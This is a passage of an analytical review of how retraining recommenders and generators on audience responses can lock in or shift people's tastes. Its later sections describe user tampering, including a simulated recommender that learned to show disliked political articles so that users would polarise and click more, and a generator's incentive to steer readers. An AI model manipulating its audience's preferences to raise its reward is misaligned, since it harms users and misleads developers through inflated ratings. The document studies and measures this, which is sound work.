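### When the model influences the response

Hardt's result needs weaker assumptions about the audience. A predictor $h$ gives each piece of content $x$ a score $h(x)$, which forecasts how people will respond. Once the predictor is live, the average response to $x$ is

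$$a\,f^*(x) + b\,h(x).$$

Here $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of the response that doesn't depend on the model. Its strength is $a>0$, and the strength of the feedback is $b$. Hardt's example is watch time, which depends on both a video's quality and the platform's forecast, because the platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently.

The developer now fits a new predictor $f_{t+1}$ to the responses collected under $f_t$, using squared error plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared score. For one piece of content, let $m$ be the average response and $v$ the new score. The developer minimises $(v-m)^2+\delta v^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $v=m/(1+\delta)$. Putting in the formula for the response,

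$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,f^* + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

A predictor that this update leaves unchanged satisfies $(1+\delta)f = a f^* + b f$, so the fixed point is

$$f_\delta = \frac{a}{1+\delta-b}\,f^*.$$

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by $b/(1+\delta)$. Retraining therefore converges to the same fixed point from any starting model if $|b|<1+\delta$. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the starting generator determines which stories can survive.

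| $a$ | $b$ | $\delta$ | Error after each round, relative to the last | Error left after 20 rounds | Where the scores settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | $0.1f^*$ |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 12% | $f^*$ |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | grows without limit | nowhere |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 3/7 | less than 0.00001% | $0.025f^*$ |

In the second row, the model's influence is nine times as strong as the stable signal, but the scores still settle in proportion to $f^*$. This happens because the stable signal adds the same amount in every round, while the effect of the first model's mistakes shrinks by a tenth each time. The style dial is the special case $a=1-\varepsilon$ and $b=\varepsilon$, with native taste as the stable signal, which is why plain retraining brought the dial back to native taste. The result also covers negative feedback, where readers turn away from what the model favours.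 The scores then overshoot in alternating directions but still converge while $|b|<1+\delta$.

With $b=3$, the penalty affects whether retraining settles as well as how fast. Without a penalty, the only stable predictor is $-0.05f^*$. It gives the lowest scores to the content that people would otherwise like best, and its influence makes those scores accurate. Retraining moves away from this predictor unless it starts exactly there. With $\delta=6$, retraining settles on scores that are in the right order but far too low. The average response is $0.175f^*$, seven times the forecast of $0.025f^*$.

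The argument also covers yes-or-no responses such as clicks, if the signal and the feedback are additive on the log-odds scale and the developer trains with the usual loss for such data.

### What survives is the order

The scores reach $f^*$ both for an audience with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$ and for one with $a=1$ and $b=0$, which the model can't influence. Without the model, the first audience would respond at a strength of only $0.1f^*$, so the model has made its responses ten times as strong while keeping its preferences in the same order. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining recovers the direction of $f^*$, meaning the relative scores of different content. To recover how strongly the audience would respond without the model, a developer also needs an estimate of $b$, which successive retrainings can supply in this simple model.

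If only the order matters, as it does for a ranker, the developer can control the feedback by normalising the scores instead of penalising them. After each round, the developer divides all the scores by their overall size, so that the deployed predictor $z_t$ always has size 1. The next fit is $a f^* + b z_t$, with $f^*$ also scaled to size 1. Whatever the value of $b$, the model's contribution now has the same size in every round and can't compound. Let $\psi_t$ be the angle between $z_t$ and $f^*$, where zero means that the relative scores match exactly. For $b\ge0$, Hardt proves that

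$$\tan\frac{\psi_{t+1}}{2} \le \frac{b}{a+b}\,\tan\frac{\psi_t}{2}.$$

The predictor converges to $f^*$ from any starting point except its exact reverse. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, a predictor that starts at 90 degrees, unrelated to the signal, comes within 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds. With $b=3$, the bound still guarantees convergence, but the bound halves only about every 21 rounds. A site that retrains monthly could therefore take years to approach its readers' tastes, and meanwhile its output would largely reflect the first model.

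Even the order of the scores can change if the model influences some content more than other content. Hardt allows the feedback to vary as $b(x)$, so the scores without a penalty settle at $s(x)/(1-b(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the stable part of the response. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 for romance and 0.3 for horror, while $b$ is 0.5 for romance and 0.8 for horror. Romance then settles at 1.0 and horror at 1.5. Retraining has converged, but romance, which readers would have preferred without the model, now ranks second. Habit-forming genres could plausibly produce this pattern.

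The model also assumes a signal that the predictor can't alter. If a developer withdraws the predictor, the term $b\,h(x)$ vanishes and responses return at once to $a f^*$. Hardt lets the signal vary over time, and if it settles, the predictor follows it to its final value. But the predictor does this regardless of what moved the signal, so the developer couldn't tell a taste that an earlier version of the predictor had permanently changed from a native one.

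### When a generator stops writing a style

Hardt allows the deployed predictor to change how often each kind of content appears by any amount, as long as none disappears. This condition matters because the derivation treats each piece of content separately. Content that appears in one record per million still has an average response, and with enough data its best score is the same as if it appeared in half the records. If content never appears, every score for it fits the records equally well.

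A ranker with a fixed catalogue can meet this condition by showing every item occasionally. A generator that imitates its own picks makes unpopular content rarer in every round. In the endings example with two drafts, only 0.3% of stories end sadly after ten rounds. If the site collects 10,000 picks per round, round 16 is the first in which the expected number of sad stories among them is below one. Once a batch contains none, a model that exactly fits its records stops writing them.

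From then on, the loop can find only the best-liked of the stories the generator still writes, which may no longer include the ones readers would like best.

Many developers train a separate reward model on the responses and then train the generator against it. The reward model is a predictor of the kind Hardt studies. Suppose its first version wrongly gives tragedies a very low score. In Hardt's setting, people keep responding to tragedies, and each round of retraining reduces the error. Here, the low score may stop the generator from writing tragedies, so the reward model never receives the responses that would have corrected it. The error can then become permanent even though readers' taste is stable.

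Several common practices make retraining less likely to eliminate styles. A penalty for departing from the starting model keeps every style's probability above zero in principle, because the solution multiplies the original probability by an exponential, which is never zero. Mixing outside stories into each round also preserves styles. Zhao and colleagues note that their results also hold separately for each prompt, so if readers keep asking for tragedies, the generator keeps writing them and collecting responses. But prompts don't protect styles that readers would enjoy but wouldn't think to request.

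A steady supply also matters when one model learns from another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes two image models, one with curators who favour warm colours and one with curators who favour cool colours. When each model's curators chose mostly from the other model's images, neither group had a reliable supply of the colours it wanted. In the other settings, the supply was steady and both models converged to strongly warm or strongly cool images.

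### Fixed tastes and the loss of variety

As in the endings example, tracking a single fixed taste removes most of the variety even if the generator starts with every style.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by rerunning the CIFAR-10 experiment using entropy, which is zero if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if the ten classes are equally common. With a single fixed taste, entropy ended at 0.03. With random switching between two equally weighted tastes, it ended at 1.10, equivalent to three equally common classes, and with five equally weighted tastes it reached 1.69.

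They also prove that several distinct tastes can preserve several styles. If the number of drafts is very large and each group strongly prefers its own style, each style's share approaches the share of picks made by the group that prefers it. If the groups have similar tastes, the generator may produce a compromise instead. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the output merged into one region when the clusters were close together.

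Minority tastes did much worse in the image experiment. When one taste accounted for 30% of the picks, entropy ended at 0.04. A 70–30 split between two classes would have given an entropy of 0.61, so the minority's images had almost vanished. Falahati and colleagues describe this as a partial collapse towards the dominant preference.

The number of drafts can cause such a collapse on its own. Suppose a share $q$ of readers always pick a sad ending if they see one, and everyone else always picks a happy ending if they can. When sad stories make up a small share $u$ of the output, about a fraction $Ku$ of the sets of $K$ drafts contain one, and a share $q$ of the readers who see it will pick it. The share of sad stories in the next round is therefore roughly $qKu$, so the style persists only if $q$ is greater than $1/K$.

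When readers choose between two drafts, any minority style disappears. This holds even if preferences are weaker, as long as the two groups' preferences are equally strong and opposite. With four drafts, a minority's style survives only if the group makes up more than a quarter of readers, and a group of 30% ends up with only 12% of the stories. With twenty drafts, the same group gets almost exactly 30%. A site that shows readers pairs could therefore lose a minority's favourite stories even though every reader has fixed tastes and picks honestly. If the generator also tailors stories to the reader, and readers' picks affect only the stories written for people like them, the two groups no longer compete.

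## The view that retraining moves taste without anyone aiming at it

The convergence results for fixed tastes hold only if some part of what readers want stays the same while the generator changes. If readers come to like whatever a site gives them, the same retraining can change their tastes, even though it only imitates their picks. Wei and colleagues work out what happens when a generator trains on people's picks from its own drafts and those people's tastes follow its output.

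### Taste that follows the output

Each story $x$ has a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ of length 1, such as scores for genre or tone. Taste is a vector $w$ in the same space, and a story's reward is the inner product $w\cdot\varphi(x)$, which is high when the story has the features readers like. Picking and retraining work as before. Once a new version is live, taste moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the average features of that version's stories, as in the drift equation from the endings example. After $t$ rounds, the original taste has a weight of $(1-\rho)^t$ in the current taste, and the rest comes from the features of the stories the generator has written since. With $\rho=0.2$, the original taste counts for 11% after ten rounds and 1% after twenty.

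The rule has some grounding in psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same equation for the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. In that version, taste moves towards each item a recommender shows, and averaging this movement over randomly drawn stories gives the rule above. The paper cites an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

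### An equilibrium at every story

If the generator trains only on its own curated output, every story is a possible end point. If the generator writes only story $x$ and taste has moved all the way to $\varphi(x)$, retraining changes nothing because the curated output contains only $x$, and taste stays where it is because it already matches that output. A generator that could write a million stories therefore has at least a million equilibria. If tastes were fixed, the loop would instead end among the stories readers like best, provided the first model could write them.

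Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges on a single story if that story starts with a large enough share of the generator's output and readers' taste starts close enough to the story's features. The thresholds depend on how different the rival stories are. For styles that share no features, with $\tau=1$ and unlimited drafts, their condition requires the generator to start by writing the winning style more than 87.5% of the time and taste to start within 0.25 of that style's feature vector. When the condition holds, the rivals' share shrinks geometrically and taste converges on the winning style.

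More drafts make the guaranteed lock-in faster. The bound implies that the odds of a rival style fall by at least 39% per round with unlimited drafts and by at least about 5% with two.

The theorem fails when readers respond to two stories in the same way. Suppose readers respond to endings but not to settings, and the generator writes two stories with happy endings, one set at sea and one in a city. Any mixture of the two is then an equilibrium, so if an imperfect round of training shifts the mixture from 90–10 to 80–20, the readers' picks won't shift it back. But if the two stories count as one item, the theorem applies again, and readers' taste can still become fixed on happy endings while the mix of settings changes.

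### When a head start beats a preference

In their introduction, Wei and colleagues claim that any item that is even slightly preferred eventually dominates. Their theorem is much narrower, and a small invented example, not from their paper, contradicts the broader claim.

A generator writes stories in two styles, A and B, which share no features. Readers lean towards A, which has a reward of 0.55 against 0.45 for B. With $\tau=1$, they pick A about 52 times in 100 when they see one story of each style. The first version of the generator writes A only 20% of the time. Let $p$ be A's share of the output and $m$ the readers' lean, the reward of A minus the reward of B. With unlimited drafts, one round gives

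$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,e^{m_t}, \qquad m_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,m_t + \rho\,(2p_{t+1}-1).$$

If taste is fixed, $m$ stays at 0.1. The odds of A start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ each round, so A passes half of the output after 14 rounds, and its share then approaches 100%.

With $\rho=0.2$, the first round still raises A's share from 20% to 21.6%. But readers have just spent a round with a generator that writes B nearly four times in five, so their lean becomes $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times(-0.57)=-0.03$, a slight preference for B. A's share falls to 21.1% in the next round, 18.8% in the one after, and below 1% by round ten. The lean approaches −1, where readers would pick B 73% of the time.

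The generator has changed its readers' taste, and no part of its objective rewarded doing so. Every round of training fitted the picks correctly.

Much slower drift can also reverse the outcome:

| $\rho$ | What happens to style A | Where taste ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes half after 14 rounds and wins | slight lean to A |
| 0.005 | passes half after 18 rounds and wins | fully A |
| 0.01 | passes half after about 36 rounds and wins | fully A |
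| 0.02 | peaks at 29% in round 10, then vanishes | fully B |
| 0.2 | peaks at 22% in round 1, then vanishes | fully B |

The outcome depends on which of two processes is faster. Readers' picks gradually make A more common, while the supply of B erodes the preference behind those picks. Anything that slows the first process helps B. With $\rho=0.01$ and two drafts instead of an unlimited number, selection runs at about half the speed, and A peaks at 28% in round 19 before B takes over. Wei and colleagues describe $K$ as governing the speed of convergence, which is right once one story has a commanding lead, but before then the number of drafts can also decide which story wins.

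The developer would see no warning in its figures. With fixed taste, the average reward rises from 0.47 to 0.55 as A takes over. With $\rho=0.2$, it rises towards 1, because readers end up wanting exactly what the generator writes. If ratings followed the reward, they would be far higher when retraining overturned readers' original preference than when it satisfied that preference.

### What the experiments separate

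Wei and colleagues ran the loop on an image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, using a classifier's class probabilities as the features. They simulated the audience with a taste vector that started entirely on one class and then followed the drift equation. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, the Luce rule with $\tau=5$ selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the generator on those for 1,000 steps. With $\rho=0.01$ and an initial taste for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With an initial taste for cats, cats came to dominate instead.

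They repeated the experiment for ten rounds with a diffusion model, an older kind of image generator. Airplanes reached between 58.3% and 59.0% in three runs with different random seeds. The team attributes the slower climb to a greater loss of image quality, which lowered the classifier's confidence.

The text version used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and AG News, a collection of news articles on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Each round produced 5,000 texts and kept 2,500. When the simulated readers preferred sports, sports articles made up more than 90% of the output by round ten. When they initially preferred science and technology, those articles came to dominate in the same way. Each topic's share fluctuated from round to round. GPT-2's output was uneven even when the team trained it only on an equal mix of real articles, so the assumption that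 each version fits its data exactly fails here.

These runs show that curation can concentrate the output of real generators, including one that writes text, but they are weak evidence for lock-in. At $\rho=0.01$, taste keeps about 82% of its original value over 20 rounds, even before counting the pull of the increasingly familiar winner. The winning class was always the one the simulated audience preferred at the start, as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem predicts for an audience with fixed taste.

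An appendix reports results with $\rho$ raised to 0.3, which should be a better test. Airplanes still came to dominate, but more slowly. The generator began with roughly equal shares of all ten classes, so its output at first pulled taste towards an even mixture and weakened the preference for airplanes. As airplanes became more common in the output, it pulled taste back towards them.

But in theory, no other class could have won that run, because when the output is balanced, drift shrinks the preferred class's lead without putting another class ahead. A more informative experiment would start with a generator that makes mostly cats and an audience that mildly prefers airplanes, then vary $\rho$. None of the image runs has that design.

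The runs also suggest that real retraining can be much slower than the equations predict. If every version fitted its picks exactly and the selection followed the unlimited-draft formula, airplanes would go from 10% to about 94% in one round at $\tau=5$, and in five rounds at $\tau=1$. In the experiment, the $\tau=1$ run was still close to balanced after 20 rounds. In the two-style example, a slower generator gave drift more time to reverse the readers' preference. If deployed systems also lag, drift that looks harmless in the equations might matter more in practice.

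### Drift with a fixed catalogue

Taste can also move when a recommender only chooses among existing items. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, a pattern known as biased assimilation. If $w$ is a person's taste and $q$ the item they see, both of length 1, then the new taste is

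$$w + \rho\,(w\cdot q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1. The inner product $w\cdot q$ measures how much the person likes the item. When it is negative, the change points away from $q$.

Repeatedly showing a reader the same item $q$ moves their taste toward $q if they start out liking it, and toward its opposite if they start out disliking it. Each exposure multiplies the part of taste along $q$ by $1+\rho$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, which divides $\tan\theta$ by $1+\rho$, where $\theta$ is the angle between taste and $q$. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and a reader barely likes horror, at 80 degrees from it. After 37 horror stories, the reader is within 10 degrees of horror. A second reader who barely dislikes horror, at 100 degrees, ends up within 10 degrees of its exact opposite.

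This makes it almost trivial for a platform to get high ratings. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it can keep showing a person any one item they like even slightly. However long this continues, the total rating lost, compared with a perfect match in every round, stays below a fixed amount. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether the platform found a person's taste or replaced it.

Personalisation doesn't prevent tastes from changing. If each reader gets the closest item in the catalogue, the tastes of all the readers around that item converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They propose keeping people's tastes where they started as a goal in its own right. Always showing the closest item fails at this because taste moves to that item and stays there, but a random mixture of items can keep taste in place. For example, if two stories lie 30 degrees either side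 of a reader's taste, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. The guarantee that this works requires a sufficiently varied catalogue, reasonably good knowledge of the reader's original taste, and readers who become less sensitive over time.

Generation makes the problem easier in one respect. An item that exactly matches a reader's taste leaves that taste unchanged under either drift rule. A catalogue may contain no such item, but a generator could in principle write one for each reader.

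Retraining on picks also shrinks the supply of less popular styles, which a fixed catalogue would preserve. In the two-style example, A is below 1% of the output by round ten. Readers rarely see it, and those who do now tend to pick B. They don't see enough of A to regain a taste for it, so they don't pick it often enough for retraining to restore it.

### Do readers grow alike or apart?

The two drift rules disagree about disliked content, and this matters most when different groups share a generator. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups of users but leave open whether their tastes converge. If every group drifts at the same rate, subtracting one group's equation from another's answers the question:

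$$w^{(1)}_{t+1}-w^{(2)}_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\left(w^{(1)}_t-w^{(2)}_t\right).$$

The generator's output cancels out of the difference between the groups' tastes, so the groups grow more alike whatever it writes. With $\rho=0.2$, the gap roughly halves every three rounds. Falahati and colleagues found that distinct groups of curators can preserve several styles when tastes are fixed. Under this kind of drift, that protection gradually disappears because the groups converge.

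Dean and Morgenstern note that under biased assimilation, by contrast, a varied population tends to split towards two poles when everyone consumes the same content. If two groups start with opposed tastes, a steady supply of tragedies would make one group love tragedies and the other hate them.

Biased assimilation also limits the effect of a head start. The readers in the two-style example like both styles somewhat, so exposure to B still increases their liking for it. With $\rho=0.2$ and the same ratio between their liking for A and for B, their lean reverses by the third round and B wins again. If they had disliked B from the start, exposure to it would have deepened their dislike and helped A. The case for accidental lock-in is therefore strongest for things an audience already finds acceptable and weaker where the generator's habits repel people. Such lock-in could occur in a good deal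 of fiction, where many readers have only mild preferences between styles.

### Nothing pulls taste back

The most serious objection to the co-evolution model, which the endings example raised, is that nothing in the model pulls readers back towards their native taste. Dean and Morgenstern's rule has the same gap.

Psychological experiments show that repetition can also reduce liking, which the drift equation rules out. Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation, in which satisfaction returns to a baseline after a change, alongside mere exposure. In experiments they cite, people's reported enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These exposures were very short, though, and growing tired of one song is not the same as losing interest in a genre.

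Curmei and colleagues also argue that a model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real behaviour. This is a reason to doubt the extreme tastes in the co-evolution model, but a weaker reason to doubt the extreme output, since a generator's readers may consume one type of story only because the site offers nothing else.

Wei and colleagues consider two more realistic responses to exposure. In one, readers respond less than proportionally to content far from their taste. In the other, readers adapt at a rate that depends on how similar the content is to what they already like. Neither change removes the single-story equilibria, because both rules move taste only when it differs from the output, and at a locked-in point the two match.

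The result is different if readers are also pulled towards their native taste. This pull adds a term $\kappa\,(w_{\text{native}}-w)$ to the drift equation, where $\kappa$ is its strength. At the old locked-in point, exposure no longer moves taste but the pull still does, unless readers natively wanted only that one story. Their taste therefore settles somewhere between that story and what they would have liked without the generator. Whether the generator's output also shifts back depends on how strong the pull is and whether the generator still writes other stories for readers to pick.

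## The view that a generator rewarded over time learns to change its audience

Lock-in can occur even if a generator isn't rewarded for changing readers' taste. If a developer also rewards the generator for what the same readers do next week and next month, it may learn to change their taste because that increases its total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans described this as user tampering in a paper first released in 2021 and published in 2023. They wrote about news and social media recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most total reward.

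### From a story to a later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans find the incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system could benefit from influencing. A decision node stands for a choice the system makes, a utility node for a reward, and a structure node for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses.

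For the story site, let $A_t$ be the story the generator writes in round $t$, $S_t$ the site's record of the reader's responses so far, and $R_t$ the reward. In the simplest diagram, the story changes the record and the record determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans show that this leaves out the reader's interests. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

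The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for taste, $w_t$. Taste affects the next response, and each story may affect later taste. Two routes now lead from a story to a reward:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t \to w_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}.$$

On the left, the reader likes tonight's story and the site records that response, which is what the developer wants. On the right, tonight's story changes the reader's taste, which changes how the reader responds to tomorrow's story, and that response earns tomorrow's reward.

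Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its reward by way of that variable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) identify this incentive graphically by a directed path from the action through the variable to the utility. The path through taste meets this criterion, but its existence doesn't show that changing taste would increase reward. In the style dial example, the performatively optimal version changed taste only if some tastes earned more reward than others. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise say that a system has an "instrumental goal" to affect taste if it both can do so and would raise its expected reward by doing so.

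### Learnable and exploited

Under the first definition, user tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect taste at some point. Under the second, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy $\pi$ takes an action that a comparison policy $\pi'$ would not. The same learning process would have produced $\pi'$ in a world where the system's actions had no effect on later taste.

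A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose a generator would earn more reward over a year by making readers love tragedy, but its developer has only three weeks of logs. The incentive exists, but the logs may contain too little evidence for training to find it. Krueger and colleagues had already separated these stages in 2020. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because the effect is hard to predict or an easier behaviour brings more reward.

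User tampering also differs from reward tampering, in which a system changes how its own performance is scored. The story site would still count visits correctly, and only the readers would have changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't work for user tampering. Those remedies work only if the hidden quantity that could be tampered with doesn't affect what the system observes next, but the audience's taste affects every response a generator learns from.

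### A simulated recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender of political articles to test whether a standard algorithm would gain clicks by changing users' tastes. The recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point for every click. There were five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others.

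The simulated users could also become polarised. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied their chance of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

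The recommender learned through tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of long-run reward for each action in each state. Industrial systems mostly use deep learning versions, but the tabular method provably converges on the best policy. It would therefore learn to tamper if tampering produced the most reward.

After training, the recommender was run for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were by then much keener on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, got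 articles that matched their original taste. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not included in training.

Showing right-wing articles first can increase a left-wing user's total clicks. Suppose that the factor is always 1.1 and that the recommender has already identified its user as strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing articles bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones bring 18, because the right-wing articles raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. In an episode of eight recommendations or fewer, showing any right-wing articles would reduce the average number of clicks.

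Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple baseline, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then always chose the source with the best average. It got about as much reward as the learned policy. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on tampering even though a cruder policy with no tampering strategy did nearly as well. But the baseline benefits from polarisation too, since its ten random picks include, on average, more than three from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, it could get up to 13 clicks from the strongly left-wing user, more than left-wing articles alone would bring. The three-phase policy would get about 14, because it uses only about seven recommendations to find out who the user is.

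The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a multi-step way of changing users if one exists and increases its reward. It provides no evidence that such a strategy would work on real audiences, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated users.

### When a generator has the same incentive

A generator's action is a whole text instead of a choice among three sources, so it could tamper with its audience while giving up less reward. To tamper, the simulated recommender had to show articles that its users disliked, which lost it clicks. A generator can write a story that suits the reader almost perfectly and leans only slightly towards a taste that would earn it more reward.

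The style dial shows how little immediate reward a generator can lose by changing a reader's taste. If a story's intensity exceeds the reader's taste by $h$, tonight's reward falls by $h^2/2$, but the change in taste is proportional to $h$. Suppose $c=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the generator matches the reader's taste exactly from then on. The later gains add up to $0.1h$ if the developer doesn't discount them. At $h=0.02$, the story lowers tonight's reward by 0.0002 and raises later rewards by a total of 0.002, ten times as much.

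A generator can have an incentive to change its audience if the same people see several outputs and training credits an output with their responses to later ones. If training credits each output only with the response to that output, the generator may still change its audience's later taste, as in the two-style example, but it has no incentive to do so.

A generator can change its audience within a single output, such as a serial novel or a long chat. If the reader gives one rating at the end, the opening chapters can change the taste by which the reader judges the ending. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that when people judge in retrospect, influencing them can be the best policy even over a single step, because the system has already changed them by the time they give the rating.

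Many language models may still lack much of the incentive to change their audience. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, argues that current training mostly reinforces what pleases users in the moment and that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Some newer methods do account for later outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds a reward from predictions of several user behaviours at different time horizons. It builds on RLUF, a 2025 system that predicted only whether a user would react positively.

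*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest recommender that is rewarded for what follows its recommendations, including longer engagement within a session and the adoption of uses beyond a person's established interests. A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed the method on several parts of its service. Rewarding new interests could reinforce changing what people want, though it also reinforces helping them find things they would have liked anyway.

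### Testing a generator against its comparison policy

In the political simulation, setting the polarising factor to 1 and retraining would easily produce the comparison policy $\pi'$. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from the order of the recommendations. This is reasonable, because showing disliked articles to a user whose leaning is already clear would otherwise make little sense.

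To apply their second definition to a generator, a developer would train two copies by the same method, one with readers whose taste can change and one with readers whose taste is fixed, and compare the stories the copies write. Two training runs always differ a little by chance, and a generator that samples its words writes a different story each time. The developer would therefore need to compare distributions of stories, and check that the difference between the two copies is larger than the difference between two runs with the same readers.

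Even then, a difference wouldn't prove steering. The earlier examples show why:

| How the generator learns | Where it ends if taste can't move | Where it ends if taste can move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style dial, refitted to the latest responses | 0.3 | 0.3 | tracking |
| Two styles, imitating readers' picks ($\rho=0.2$) | style A | style B | lock-in |
| Style dial, maximising long-run reward | 0.3 | 0.5 | steering |

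Under the second definition alone, the two-style generator would count as exploiting its readers, even though imitation training doesn't reward it for anything they do later. So a developer also has to check whether the training rewards later responses, which the first definition requires.

The bigger obstacle is finding readers whose taste can't change. A developer could use new readers for every story, but then the generator couldn't learn each reader's taste from past responses. The two copies might differ for that harmless reason alone.

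Simulated readers have a related problem. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* reports a test in which changing five-star ratings in users' histories to one star led its simulator to update its predictions of their feedback. The update may reflect an inference that these users had different tastes all along, or that their tastes had changed. To freeze taste in such a simulator, a developer would have to separate these two kinds of update. The distinction starts to matter when the simulator runs for ten rounds in a row, as it did when the paper compared the total rewards of different policies.

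Real people's taste is hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form preferences while answering a question, so their answers depend on its wording and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. They conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention.

Everitt and colleagues isolate the effect that posts have on clicks by changing opinions. They define it as how likely someone is to click on a default post after a different post has influenced their opinion. To measure such an effect, a site could randomly assign readers to a month of tragedies or a month of mixed stories, then show everyone the same new stories and compare the responses. A difference would show that content changes later responses, which is part of what makes tampering learnable, but it wouldn't show whether a particular generator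 had learned to use the effect.

### Estimating the change before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to give developers a way to predict how an untried recommender would change users' tastes. Their method uses records from past recommenders to learn how tastes change.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could see. At each step, a user saw a set of items and picked one by a rule much like the Luce rule. They trained a neural network on 7,500 ten-step histories to predict each user's next taste from the items shown and picked earlier, assuming the choice rule was known. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they had the network simulate a pick, added it to the history and repeated the process.

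To decide which changes to count as harmful, they used two reference points: the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which they call the natural shift. They scored each recommender by how much a user with each taste would have valued its items. The penalised recommenders maximised an equally weighted sum of both scores and ordinary engagement.

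| Recommender | Engagement | Worth to initial taste | Worth to natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender raised engagement by 31%, but by serving items that would have been worth nothing to the users as they were at the start. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty largely prevented this change. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic one. A company that cared mainly about engagement would have little reason to accept that loss.

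These figures come from the users' true tastes, which no developer can see. The learned network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it badly underestimated the harm. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's items were worth 1.28 to users' initial taste and 2.05 to their natural taste, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. A developer who rejected only recommenders with negative scores would have approved this one. The team also made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could earn more reward by changing users' tastes.

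The natural shift is harder to define for a generator because it has no catalogue to draw from at random. Randomly chosen stories by human authors might serve instead, but a library of romances would imply different natural tastes from a library of thrillers.

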